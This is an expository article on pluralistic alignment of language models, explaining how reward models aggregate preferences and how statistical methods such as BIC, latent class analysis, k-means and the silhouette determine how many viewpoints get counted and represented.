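# How many distinct viewpoints a pluralistic AI model should represent, and who decides

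## What it means for a model to represent several viewpoints

Pluralistic alignment is a field of AI research that aims to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, serve users with conflicting values without pretending that those users all want the same answer. A viewpoint is a position or pattern of positions that some people hold on a contested question, such as whether a city should close more of its streets to cars. A developer who wants a model to represent several viewpoints needs some idea of how many there are. Some developers choose a number openly, while others set it through an earlier technical decision and may never notice that they did.

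### One reward model for everyone

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers collect preference data, which record which of two or more responses a person preferred. Later assistants followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used. First, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

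Developers still train reward models in much this way, though the preference judgments no longer come only from people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often generated by language models in place of human raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, also describes a shift towards model-generated feedback.

The reward model gives each response y a score, r(y). The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

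P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two options have equal scores, each has an even predicted chance of being chosen. A wider gap makes the prediction more certain. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula has no term for the person who made the choice. Suppose that 60 per cent of the labels favour one response over another. The best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60 people firmly prefer the first response and 40 firmly prefer the second, or all 100 people waver and would each pick the first response six times in ten. The first population contains two viewpoints and the second contains one, weakly held, but both produce the same reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha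 and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noisy readings of a single truth. InstructGPT's labellers agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons went to a single contractor, so the data could seldom show where the contractors disagreed.

Halpern and colleagues also show that, given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the model's averaged scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores an option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the score.

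*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose there is also a balanced reply that touches on both, and 100 annotators rank the three. Forty-five rank the religious reply first, the balanced one second and the secular one last, and another 45 rank them in the reverse order. The remaining ten put the balanced reply first and split evenly over which of the other two comes second. Although only ten annotators like the balanced reply best, it beats each of the others by 55 to 45 and so earns the highest score.

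Its lead is small, about 0.2, but the last stage of training can magnify it. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where β sets the strength of the training, and then rescales. With β at 10, a model that gave the three replies equally often before this stage gives the balanced one about 79 per cent of the time afterwards. This has some merit, since nobody who gets the balanced reply gets the one they like least. Still, 90 people get their second choice, and the finished model keeps no record of the two camps.

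Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a 55 to 45 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous choice. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) reports that in text annotations examined by Google's researchers, people who identified as Black agreed with the majority label significantly less often than other annotators did. Their views therefore tend to be lost when dataset builders keep only the majority label.

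### Three forms of pluralism

What should a model do instead? Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separated three answers, and most later work uses their terms.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whichever perspective it is asked to adopt. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

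Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare how three kinds of pluralistic model would answer whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented population, 50 per cent want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic model describes all three positions in one answer. A steerable model instructed to prioritise access for people with limited mobility explains that priority and applies it in its answer. A distributionally pluralistic model argues for one position each time, and over many conversations it argues for the three in the proportions 50, 30 and 20.

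These behaviours can conflict. The distributional model has a one-in-five chance of presenting the case for current access in any one answer, while the Overton model presents it every time, perhaps at the same length as the majority's. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window can create a false balance between views, that distributional pluralism repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, and that a steerable model can reduce a group to a stereotype if the label is too broad.

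The distinction also helps clarify a dispute about how ordinary training affects the range of views a model expresses. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment on multiple-choice survey questions, using a distance on which 0 means a perfect match with human respondents. For Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and most of the other models they tested moved the same way. Other researchers had seen a narrowing in open-ended answers too, but *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of it to the removal of poor responses and to longer answers that combined the content of several earlier ones. Both findings can hold, because a long answer can include several positions even when the model has to pick only one on a multiple-choice question.

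Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose judgments count, which the three forms leave open. A developer might measure success against a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band, and the results may differ. In their example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 per cent of one group say yes, compared with 20 per cent of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

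### Where a number enters

A number of viewpoints can enter a system at four points, and different people may be in charge of each.

Viewpoints can be left out as early as data collection. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's outputs were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and their rankings could not add a view that none of them held. The choice of raters matters even for judgments that look technical. Davani and Prabhakaran cite research in which South Asian women were 53 per cent less likely than White men to rate a conversation as safe.

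Recruiting a wider range of raters is not enough to capture their viewpoints, because they can choose only among the responses they are shown. A rater with traditional views who sees four secular responses will pick one of them, and the data will show a secular preference. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. The models' English responses matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. These responses leaned heavily towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and from economic and physical security. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised that to 60 per cent.

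The number of viewpoints can also mean the number of reward models. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu et al., 2025) describes systems that keep separate parameters for each user or group of users. A developer can fit one reward model for everybody, one per person, or anything in between, including a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from a set number of hidden groups. Most people give too little feedback for a system to learn much about them individually, so developers often pool users with similar preferences and have to decide how many pools to use.

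The third point is the answer itself. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that when Meta released its Llama 4 models, it said it wanted them to articulate "both sides of a contentious issue". Limiting an answer on car-free streets to two sides would leave somebody out. But Wu and Bodhwani observe that under equal weighting, a perspective gains influence when someone splits it in two, though nobody has changed their mind. If the answer on car-free streets gives equal room to three positions, and its author then separates exemptions for residents from exemptions for deliveries, the case for exemptions grows from a third of the answer to half. Leaving the count to the model would not be neutral either. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test that draws on online debates about 100 topics, asks models to count the distinct opinions in a set of arguments.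 The models systematically counted too many because they split single opinions into several.

Measuring how well a model covers viewpoints requires deciding what full coverage would be. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had about 1,200 Americans vote on one another's statements, then grouped people who voted similarly and treated each group as one viewpoint. Their procedure chose the number of groups separately for each question, and it found six for gun control. A model's score is the share of those viewpoints that its answer covers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* instead breaks people's responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model makes. One person may contribute several claims, and opponents may share one, so the number of claims doesn't show how many groups there are.

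Only Overton pluralism always requires a count of viewpoints. A finite answer presents a specific set of views, and an evaluator needs a total to compare that set with. Steerable pluralism requires a count only when the developer offers users a fixed list of perspectives or tests the model against one. If users describe their outlook in their own words, the developer must still decide which requests to refuse but doesn't have to count the viewpoints it allows.

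Distributional pluralism can work without dividing people into groups, because it compares how often a model and a population give each answer. On a survey, the pollster has already divided the possible answers into options. For open-ended writing, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual human responses and uses no predefined categories. But someone still has to choose the population, and a developer who wants to detect the reversed groups in Wu and Bodhwani's example has to specify the groups.

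### A fact about people or a choice

"How many viewpoints are there?" can be a question about a population, like how many languages people speak in a city, or about what to do, like how many languages the city should print its forms in. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) makes this distinction for cluster analysis, the branch of statistics that sorts things into groups. Researchers with a "realist" aim want to discover a structure that exists whether or not they look for it. Those with a "constructive" aim divide the data because the division is useful, whether or not the parts differ in any essential way. A biologist who sorts specimens into species usually has the realist aim, while a shop that sorts its customers into five segments may only need the division to be useful.

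Hennig does not think the line is sharp. Data never reveal real groups unaided, since researchers must first say what would make a group real. Biologists find clusters at the level of the subspecies, the species and the family, and the measurements alone do not tell them which level they wanted. Opinion has the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues scored their participants on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. In every country people differed widely, but their scores formed a single hump around the middle. A developer could cut that hump into four quarters and find plenty of people in each. The four would be a useful description of the range, and no evidence of four camps. (Camps might still exist on issues that those two scales miss.)

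Even a count based on people's own votes depends on choices. About 5 per cent of participants held one of the six viewpoints on gun control, a mixed position that favoured regulation but protected gun rights. The votes don't determine whether 5 per cent is a significant swath of the population, and a rule that required 10 per cent would have excluded this viewpoint. The two readings can also be wrong in different ways. More data can show that a population does not have six opinion groups, but it may not fix a decision to present six views if that decision is unfair or impractical.

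In an invented example, 100 people belong to three blocs and vote on two statements, X and Y.

| Bloc | People | Agree with X | Agree with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70% | 90% |
| B | 40 | 70% | 90% |
| C | 10 | 70% | 10% |

Here the three blocs exist by construction, but a method that uses only the votes may still sort these people into one, two or three groups. The number matters most to the ten people in bloc C.

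## Choosing the number of groups by statistical fit

If votes on X and Y are unrelated within each bloc, a mixture model fitted to the votes in that table would find one group. Such a model detects groups through answers that tend to go together, but here votes on X don't help predict votes on Y, because 70 per cent of every bloc agree with X. A single group in which 70 per cent agree with X and 82 per cent agree with Y predicts each of the four possible pairs of votes exactly as well as the three blocs do. The model could detect the ten people in bloc C only if they also disagreed with everyone else about something besides Y.

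To choose the number of groups by statistical fit, researchers compare how well models with one group, two groups, and so on account for people's answers.

### Likelihood and the price of a parameter

Latent class analysis is the usual mixture model for survey answers. It describes each group, or class, by its share of the population and, for each statement, the probability that a member agrees. Within a group, the model treats a person's answers as independent. Suppose one group makes up 60 per cent of the population and its members agree with two statements with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, while in the other group the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with both statements is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.44. The first group contributes 0.432 of this, so someone who agrees with both has a 98 per cent chance of belonging to it.

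The likelihood, L, is the probability of all the recorded answers under the model. It is the product of these figures over everyone in the sample. Researchers use its natural logarithm, ln L, because that turns the product into a sum. For yes-or-no answers, ln L is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

The number of groups can't be chosen by highest likelihood alone, because adding a group never makes the best fit worse. Copying one group in the best three-group model, and splitting that group's share between the original and the copy, gives a four-group model with the same predictions. The best four-group model must therefore fit at least as well. It usually fits slightly better, because the extra group can match chance patterns in the sample. Choosing by likelihood alone would eventually lead to a separate group for every distinct set of answers.

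Information criteria therefore add a penalty for each of the p parameters that the model has to estimate. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where n is the number of people:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

With both AIC and BIC, the researcher picks the number of groups with the lowest score. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict the answers of new people from the same population. BIC approximates how probable the data are under each number of groups, averaged over the possible parameter values. If every number of groups seemed equally likely beforehand, the one with the lowest BIC is the most probable. According to *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, 2018), BIC converges on the true number as the data grow, provided that one of the candidate models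 is true and some technical conditions hold, while AIC has a marked tendency to choose too many groups.

In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 people respond to ten yes-or-no statements. A model with k groups needs ten agreement probabilities and a share of respondents for each group. The shares sum to 1, so only k − 1 of them need to be estimated, and the model has p = 11k − 1 free parameters.

| Groups (k) | p | ln L | AIC | BIC |
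|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6,000 | 12,020 | 12,069 |
| 2 | 21 | −5,800 | 11,642 | 11,745 |
| 3 | 32 | −5,750 | 11,564 | **11,721** |
| 4 | 43 | −5,725 | **11,536** | 11,747 |
| 5 | 54 | −5,716 | 11,540 | 11,805 |

AIC is best with four groups, and BIC is best with three. These results are compatible because the fourth group slightly improves prediction, but the evidence for it is too weak to include it in the most probable model.

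Now suppose the survey covers 10,000 people, who hold the same opinions in the same proportions. Every ln L is ten times as large, while ln n rises by a third, from 6.9 to 9.2. BIC is about 115,295 for three groups, 114,896 for four and 114,817 for five, so it is now lowest for five. The number of groups with the lowest BIC changes from three to four at roughly 1,600 people and from four to five at roughly 5,200. If a developer reported "three viewpoints" from the first survey and "five viewpoints" from the second, the difference would come mostly from the sizes of the surveys.

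### How large a group has to be

The formula for BIC implies a minimum size for a group. In the invented survey, one more group adds 11 parameters and so raises the penalty by 11 ln n. BIC falls only if 2 ln L rises by more than that. Suppose that the new group has m members, that giving them their own pattern raises ln L by g for each of them, and that nobody else's fit changes. BIC then admits the group only if

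m × g > (11/2) ln n

A gain of 0.5 means that a member's answers are about 1.65 times as probable as before. At that gain, BIC requires a group to have about 76 members in a sample of 1,000 (7.6 per cent) and about 102 in a sample of 10,000 (1 per cent). AIC requires about 22 in either case, because its penalty does not depend on sample size. About 5 per cent of participants supported the mixed position on gun control that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. Under this example's assumptions, BIC would miss a group with that share in a sample of 1,000 and easily find it in a sample of 10,000. The model averages the preferences of people in a missed group into another group.

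So a developer who chooses BIC and a budget for participants also roughly determines the smallest minority the method can recognise. Two other choices affect this threshold. One is the questionnaire. If the developer adds ten more statements that the minority answers like everyone else, each group needs 21 parameters instead of 11, and the minority needs about 146 members in 1,000 to be recognised instead of 76, even though its disagreements with the majority haven't changed.

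The other is how distinctive the group's answers are. The drop to 1 per cent helps small groups less than it seems to, because a mixture model weights each group's pattern by the group's share, so members of a small group must stand out more to reach the same gain. By a rough calculation, a 7.6 per cent group reaches a gain of 0.5 when its own pattern makes a member's answers about ten times as probable as the rest of the model does, while a 1 per cent group needs a factor of about 65. Large samples let BIC find small groups whose members agree on a great deal, but it may still miss groups of the same size whose members agree less.

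Some researchers also choose a minimum group size themselves. *Coping with online racism*, which uses latent class analysis to group people by how they respond to racism online, requires every class to exceed 10 per cent of the sample so that no class consists of outliers. This is a sensible precaution against chance groupings in a small sample. But in a sample of 10,000 it would exclude a group of 900 people, however clearly they differed from everyone else, so the minimum becomes a judgment about whom to count.

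### Held-out answers, clear membership and simulated comparisons

Researchers can check prediction most directly by setting some people aside, fitting each model to the rest, and computing the likelihood of the held-out people's answers. This check needs no penalty, because a group that reflects an accident in the fitting data won't help to predict those answers. AIC approximates much the same quantity while leaving all the data available for fitting.

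A developer who plans to assign each user to a group may care more about whether the assignments are clear. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a penalty for doubt about membership:

ICL = BIC + 2E, where E = −Σ τ ln τ

Here τ is the model's probability that a given person belongs to a given group, and the sum runs over all people and all groups. A person whom the model places with certainty adds nothing to E, while someone split evenly between two groups adds ln 2, or 0.69. In the survey of 1,000, BIC was 24 points better for three groups than for two. If the three-group model left 18 more people evenly split between two groups than the two-group model did, the two-group model would have the better ICL.

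Celeux and his co-authors illustrate the difference between BIC and ICL with 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, each recorded as a duration and a waiting time until the next eruption. The plotted data form two obvious clusters. Three groups score slightly better on BIC, because one cluster departs a little from the model's bell shape and a third group improves the fit. Two groups score clearly better on ICL. But ICL's penalty can also hide real groups that overlap, as political camps often do. In this respect ICL is close to the silhouette, a score of how much nearer people are to their own group than to the next nearest one.

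Latent class researchers also rely on a significance test. The ordinary version would compare the gain in 2 ln L from an extra group with a standard statistical table. That table does not apply to mixtures, since the smaller model is the larger one with a group's share set to zero or with two groups made identical. The bootstrapped likelihood ratio test replaces the table with simulation:

1. Fit models with k and k + 1 groups to the real data and record the gain in 2 ln L.
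2. Use the fitted k-group model to generate many artificial data sets, in which there are k groups by construction.
3. Fit both models to each artificial data set and record the gain each time.
4. If the real gain is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the artificial ones, reject k groups and test k + 1 against k + 2.

The test is slow, and Celeux and colleagues note that it is somewhat biased because the artificial data come from a model fitted to the real data.

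These methods often disagree. In *Many, more, most*, a latent class study of adolescents in residential psychiatric care, BIC was lowest for three classes and AIC for seven, while the bootstrapped test supported four. Adding the fourth class raised 2 ln L by 44 and added 12 parameters. The penalty for those parameters was 24 under AIC and, at that sample size, about 67 under BIC, so the fourth class improved AIC but worsened BIC. The researchers chose four classes, partly because they made clinical sense.

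Simulations give mixed evidence on how often these methods recover the right number of groups. *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007) simulated samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 people from known classes. BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrapped test was very consistent. But *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* cites work by Steinley and Brusco in which fit indices, including BIC, found the correct number only 42 per cent of the time with 1,000 cases.

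How many groups BIC finds depends heavily on where the groups lie. One test case in *Confidence set for mixture order selection* (Casa and Ferrari, 2025) resembles a familiar political picture, with two camps of 45 per cent each on opposite sides of a scale and a group of 10 per cent between them. BIC found all three groups in about 3 per cent of samples of 100 and in about a third of samples of 1,000. The middle group is as large as bloc C, but BIC usually misses it because the edges of the two big camps overlap it.

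Casa and Ferrari's remedy is to report a set of plausible numbers instead of one. They start with the number BIC picks, compare every other number with it, and keep those they cannot show from the data to be worse. In samples of 1,000 from the two-camp case, their 95 per cent set contained the true number 97 per cent of the time, but held about four candidates on average. For a much-studied dataset of 82 galaxy velocities, BIC picks four groups, and their set contains four, five and six.

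Two analyses can agree on the number of groups but disagree on what the groups are. Celeux and colleagues fitted four groups to a standard data set of enzyme measurements under two starting assumptions about group sizes. The fourth group came from splitting the largest group in two under one assumption, and was a new group of about 1 per cent at the far end of the scale under the other. Both overall curves were very similar to the curve for three groups, and the one with the tiny group was nearly identical to it. If the data had been people's opinions, only the second fit would have given a tiny minority its own group.

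### Why more data can keep adding groups

The number of groups in the invented survey may have risen from three to five because the larger sample made two more real groups detectable. But extra groups can also appear because the model's assumptions about what a group looks like are wrong.

Latent class analysis assumes that answers are independent within a group. If a survey about car-free streets includes two statements that mean nearly the same thing, people who agree with one will mostly agree with the other, even within a single camp. The model can reproduce that link only by splitting the camp into people who accept both statements and people who reject both. Differences in strength of conviction within a camp have a similar effect. Few real groups will fit the model's assumptions exactly, and *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls such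 mismatches "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice".

In a Bayesian mixture model, the analyst gives each possible number of groups a starting probability and updates it on the data to get a posterior probability. If the groups have exactly the assumed shape, the posterior settles on the true number as the data grow. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the shape is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of any particular number goes to zero. With more data, the model has to match the population's distribution more closely, and no fixed number of wrongly shaped groups can match it perfectly. If the analyst caps the number of groups, the posterior typically concentrates on the cap.

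Experiments by Cai and colleagues show that this can happen at ordinary sample sizes. They fitted mixtures of bell curves to samples of up to 10,000 points. The posterior settled on two groups when the data came from two bell curves, but the favoured number kept rising with sample size when the two curves had sharper peaks and longer tails. It also rose when only 1 per cent of the points came from a distribution of the wrong shape. On genetic data from mouse brain cells, the model recovered the accepted number of cell types from 100 cells, then overshot it by more and more as the researchers increased the sample to about 3,000.

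The theorem concerns Bayesian posteriors, but BIC behaves similarly. If another group improves the fit by a fixed average amount per person, however small, the total gain grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only with ln n, so the gain exceeds the penalty once n is large enough. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data BIC tends to choose many groups, sometimes the highest number on offer, as it did in the survey of 10,000. Held-out likelihood doesn't prevent this either, because a group that compensates for a wrongly assumed shape does improve prediction.

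Yes-or-no surveys limit how many groups a model can need. Ten statements allow only 1,024 different sets of answers, and a model with one group for each set could reproduce any population's answers exactly. With continuous measurements, the number of groups can keep growing. Even so, the limit for ten statements is far higher than the handful of groups a developer may want.

Some researchers try to avoid choosing a number by using a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model that allows for infinitely many groups and is used to estimate how many appear in the sample. This method has a different flaw, which appears even when the model assumes the right shape for each group. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows this with data that all come from one bell curve, whose exact width is built into the model. As the data grow, the posterior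 probability that there is one group goes to zero, when it should go to one. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the result to a wide class of such models and data. Models that start from infinitely many groups therefore describe the overall spread of opinion well but count groups poorly. Assigning a prior probability to each finite number of groups fixes this flaw, but it leads back to the models in Cai and colleagues' theorem.

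### Tolerating a wrong shape

One response is to use a more flexible shape, such as a lopsided bell curve, or to fit many small groups and merge those that overlap. Celeux and colleagues report that flexible shapes often give much better counts of the groups. But these shapes mostly delay the problem, because the theorem applies to any shape that is not exactly right.

Another response is to stop treating the recorded data as exact, as Miller and Dunson (2015) proposed in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. They assume that the data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that would fit the model, and they compute the probability of each number of groups given only that the ideal data lie close to the recorded data. This is roughly equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of people and a smaller α tolerates more misfit. The evidence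 then counts as coming from fewer than α people, however many take part.

Miller and Dunson introduce the idea with a fair coin whose tosses are recorded with slight errors, giving 51 per cent heads. With enough tosses, the standard analysis favours an unfair coin. The coarsened analysis, with α set at 1,250 to tolerate errors of about two percentage points, still favours a fair coin at 51 per cent heads, but an unfair one at 56 per cent. On data from two lopsided groups, the standard posterior kept adding groups as the sample grew to 10,000, while the coarsened one stabilised at two. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses the same method to sort blood cells into types, because samples in that field are so large that small errors in the assumed shape of a group have large effects.

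The weakness is that somebody has to choose α. A rough calculation for the invented survey treats a vast sample as equivalent to α people and applies BIC's penalty at that size. The best number of groups is then two if α is 500, three if it is 1,250, and four if it is 2,000. The number no longer changes with the size of the survey, but it now depends on how much misfit the analyst will accept. Laboratory scientists may be able to choose α from what they know about their instruments, but there is no instrument to calibrate for opinions, so choosing α comes close to choosing the number of viewpoints.

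A more modest reply is that the method need not discover a true number of groups. Miller and Dunson argue that a model is often a tool for understanding data, and that a simple one can serve better than one that fits every detail. This is the constructive aim that Hennig describes. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) treats a "true" number as meaningful only when the data really come from separate sources. A recording of several neurons meets this condition, so there is a true number to find even if the shape of each neuron's signal is unclear. Opinions rarely come from sources as distinct as neurons, so the more modest reply seems the right default for them.

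The number of groups can depend on the sample size without being arbitrary. A researcher can check by fitting the model to a quarter of the people, then half, then all of them. If the number climbs at every step, it mainly reflects the sample size, but if it stays at three over a wide range, three is a reasonable summary. Cai and colleagues accept that counts from a finite sample may be useful when analysts take this dependence into account.

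### Finding a minority in a simulated crowd

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested BIC on the kind of preference data used to train AI systems. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, they simulated 150 users who judged pairs of short clips of a hopping robot. Of these users, 110 preferred the robot to move forward quickly, and the other 40 preferred it to jump high. The researchers gave the method only the users' choices.

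The researchers first reduced each user's choices to a single weight measuring how closely that user follows the main pattern of agreement in the crowd. They then fitted mixtures of bell curves to the 150 weights and used BIC to choose the number of curves. After the robot had trained for 25,000 steps, two curves gave the best BIC score, and they matched the majority and the minority fairly reliably. When the researchers worked out each inferred group's preferences separately, the results were wrong about 1 per cent of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

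Using a single weight made it easier for the minority to qualify as a separate group. An extra bell curve has only three parameters, so by the earlier formula 40 members need a gain of about 0.19 each. A latent class model of 100 separate comparisons would have 101 parameters per group and need a gain of more than 6 each. However, two groups that differ from the majority in unrelated ways could receive similar weights, and the method might then not tell them apart.

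After 100,000 steps, BIC selected one group. The 40 users still valued height and the 110 still valued speed, but the robot had learned to do both at once. Clips that were better on one count were usually better on the other, so the two groups made the same choices. The number of groups thus depended on the clips as well as the people. If a developer finds one group in a set of preference data, the users may agree, or the options they compared may not have revealed their disagreement.

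Chhan and colleagues tested two sharply opposed goals on simulated users. Their method requires every user to judge every pair, but people who rate chatbot responses usually see only a few comparisons each, and seldom the same ones.

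## Choosing the number by how well the groups separate

A developer can also group people without modeling how they came to their answers. Such methods treat each person as a point, with people who answer alike close together. They then search for a partition (a division that puts everyone in exactly one group) with compact groups that are far apart. These methods are fast and produce a map that participants can look at, which suits public consultations.

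### k-means and the silhouette

The commonest such method is k-means. The analyst supplies the number of groups, k, and the method looks for the partition that minimises the total squared distance between people and the mean of their group:

W = Σ ‖x − μ‖²

Here x is a person's position, μ is the mean position of that person's group, and the sum runs over everyone. The usual algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean position of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. Different starting centres can lead to different groups, so software usually runs the algorithm several times and keeps the grouping with the lowest W.

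K-means assumes round groups of similar size and can merge a small, dense group into a large one, according to teaching notes from EPFL, a Swiss university. Suppose 900 people are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on some scale, and another 50 are all at 13. With two groups, separating the 50 from the 900 would give a W of 7,500. Splitting the 900 near the middle and adding the 50 to the upper half lowers W to about 3,200, so k-means does that instead. With three groups, the 50 still share a group with part of the majority, and they get their own only with four.

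As with likelihood, k can't be chosen by finding the lowest W, because W keeps falling as groups are added. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) mention the "folklore" remedy of plotting W against k and looking for an elbow, the point after which W falls more slowly. Many plots have no clear elbow, so statisticians have devised cluster validity indices, which score how compact and well separated the groups are.

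Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed the one that matters most here. For each person, let a be the average distance to the other members of their own group, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The person's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the person is much closer to their own group than to any other. A value of 0 means they are equally close to two groups, and a negative value means they are closer to another group than to their own. Someone alone in a group gets 0 by convention. To choose k, the analyst averages s over everyone for each candidate k and picks the k with the highest average.

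Suppose six people hold opinions at 0, 1, 10, 11, 13 and 14 on a scale, which look like three pairs, two of them fairly close together. If the last four people form one group, the person at 11 is on average 2 points from the others in it and 10.5 points from the people at 0 and 1, so s is 8.5/10.5, or 0.81. If the pairs are separate, that person is 1 point from their partner and on average 2.5 from the pair at 13 and 14, so s drops to 0.6. The average over all six people is about 0.83 for two groups and 0.74 for three, so choosing the number with the higher average merges the two nearby pairs.

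The silhouette merges the two pairs only because of the people at 0 and 1. Without those two people, it would keep the pairs separate. A consultation that recruits a few people with very distant views can therefore erase a distinction among everyone else. If the last pair stood at 15 and 16 instead of 13 and 14, three groups would score higher than two, by 0.83 to 0.77.

The same thing can happen with real voters. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting*, grouped the 11,315 ballots from a 2017 council election in the Pentland Hills ward of Edinburgh, where voters ranked up to seven candidates. The silhouette score was highest for two groups, one centred on a ballot for the two Conservatives and the other on a ballot that put the two Scottish National Party candidates first. A three-group split also scored well, and its groups closely matched the parties of voters'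 first choices. An analyst who takes the highest score would miss the third group, which centred on a ballot for the Liberal Democrat and the Labour candidate.

Rousseeuw warned against taking a high average silhouette at face value. In one of his examples, seven objects are identical and the eighth is far away. Splitting them into two groups, with the outlier alone in one, gives an average of 0.88. In a consultation, that outlier could be one person with unusual views or someone clicking at random.

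### Other scores for the same groups

The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. With n people, it is

CH = (B / (k − 1)) / (W / (n − k))

where B is the total squared distance of everyone from the overall mean, minus W. A higher score is better. The Davies–Bouldin index looks at how easily each group could be confused with another. For a pair of groups, it adds their members' average distances from their own means and divides the total by the distance between the two means. It takes the worst such figure for each group and averages these over the groups, so a lower score is better.

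The two indices disagree about the six people:

| Score | Two groups | Three groups | Preferred number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.83 | 0.74 | Two |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 67 | 185 | Three |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.17 | 0.26 | Two |

Calinski–Harabasz is highest at three groups because splitting the four people on the right reduces W from 10.5 to 1.5. The other two scores penalise any group that has a near neighbour. With so few people, Davies–Bouldin is unreliable for higher numbers of groups, because a group of one has no internal spread and so scores well. The developer has to choose an index, and that choice in effect decides whether two camps three points apart are different enough to need separate representation.

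None of these three scores can be calculated for a single group, so none can be used to show that a public is united. The silhouette's b depends on the nearest other group, so Rousseeuw assumes that k is more than one. Calinski–Harabasz would divide by zero, and Davies–Bouldin would have no second group to compare with the first. For people spread evenly along a line, with no camps, the silhouette averages about 0.63 for two groups and 0.59 for three. Software that chose the number of groups by silhouette would therefore report two.

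The gap statistic avoids this problem. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the spread within groups with the spread one would expect in data without any groups:

Gap(k) = E[ln W under the reference] − ln W

The reference is usually an even spread over the range of the data, and the analyst estimates its expected value by simulation. Chen's *Counting Clusters* describes the procedure as starting from one group and working upwards. The standard rule is to pick the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1, after an allowance for simulation error.

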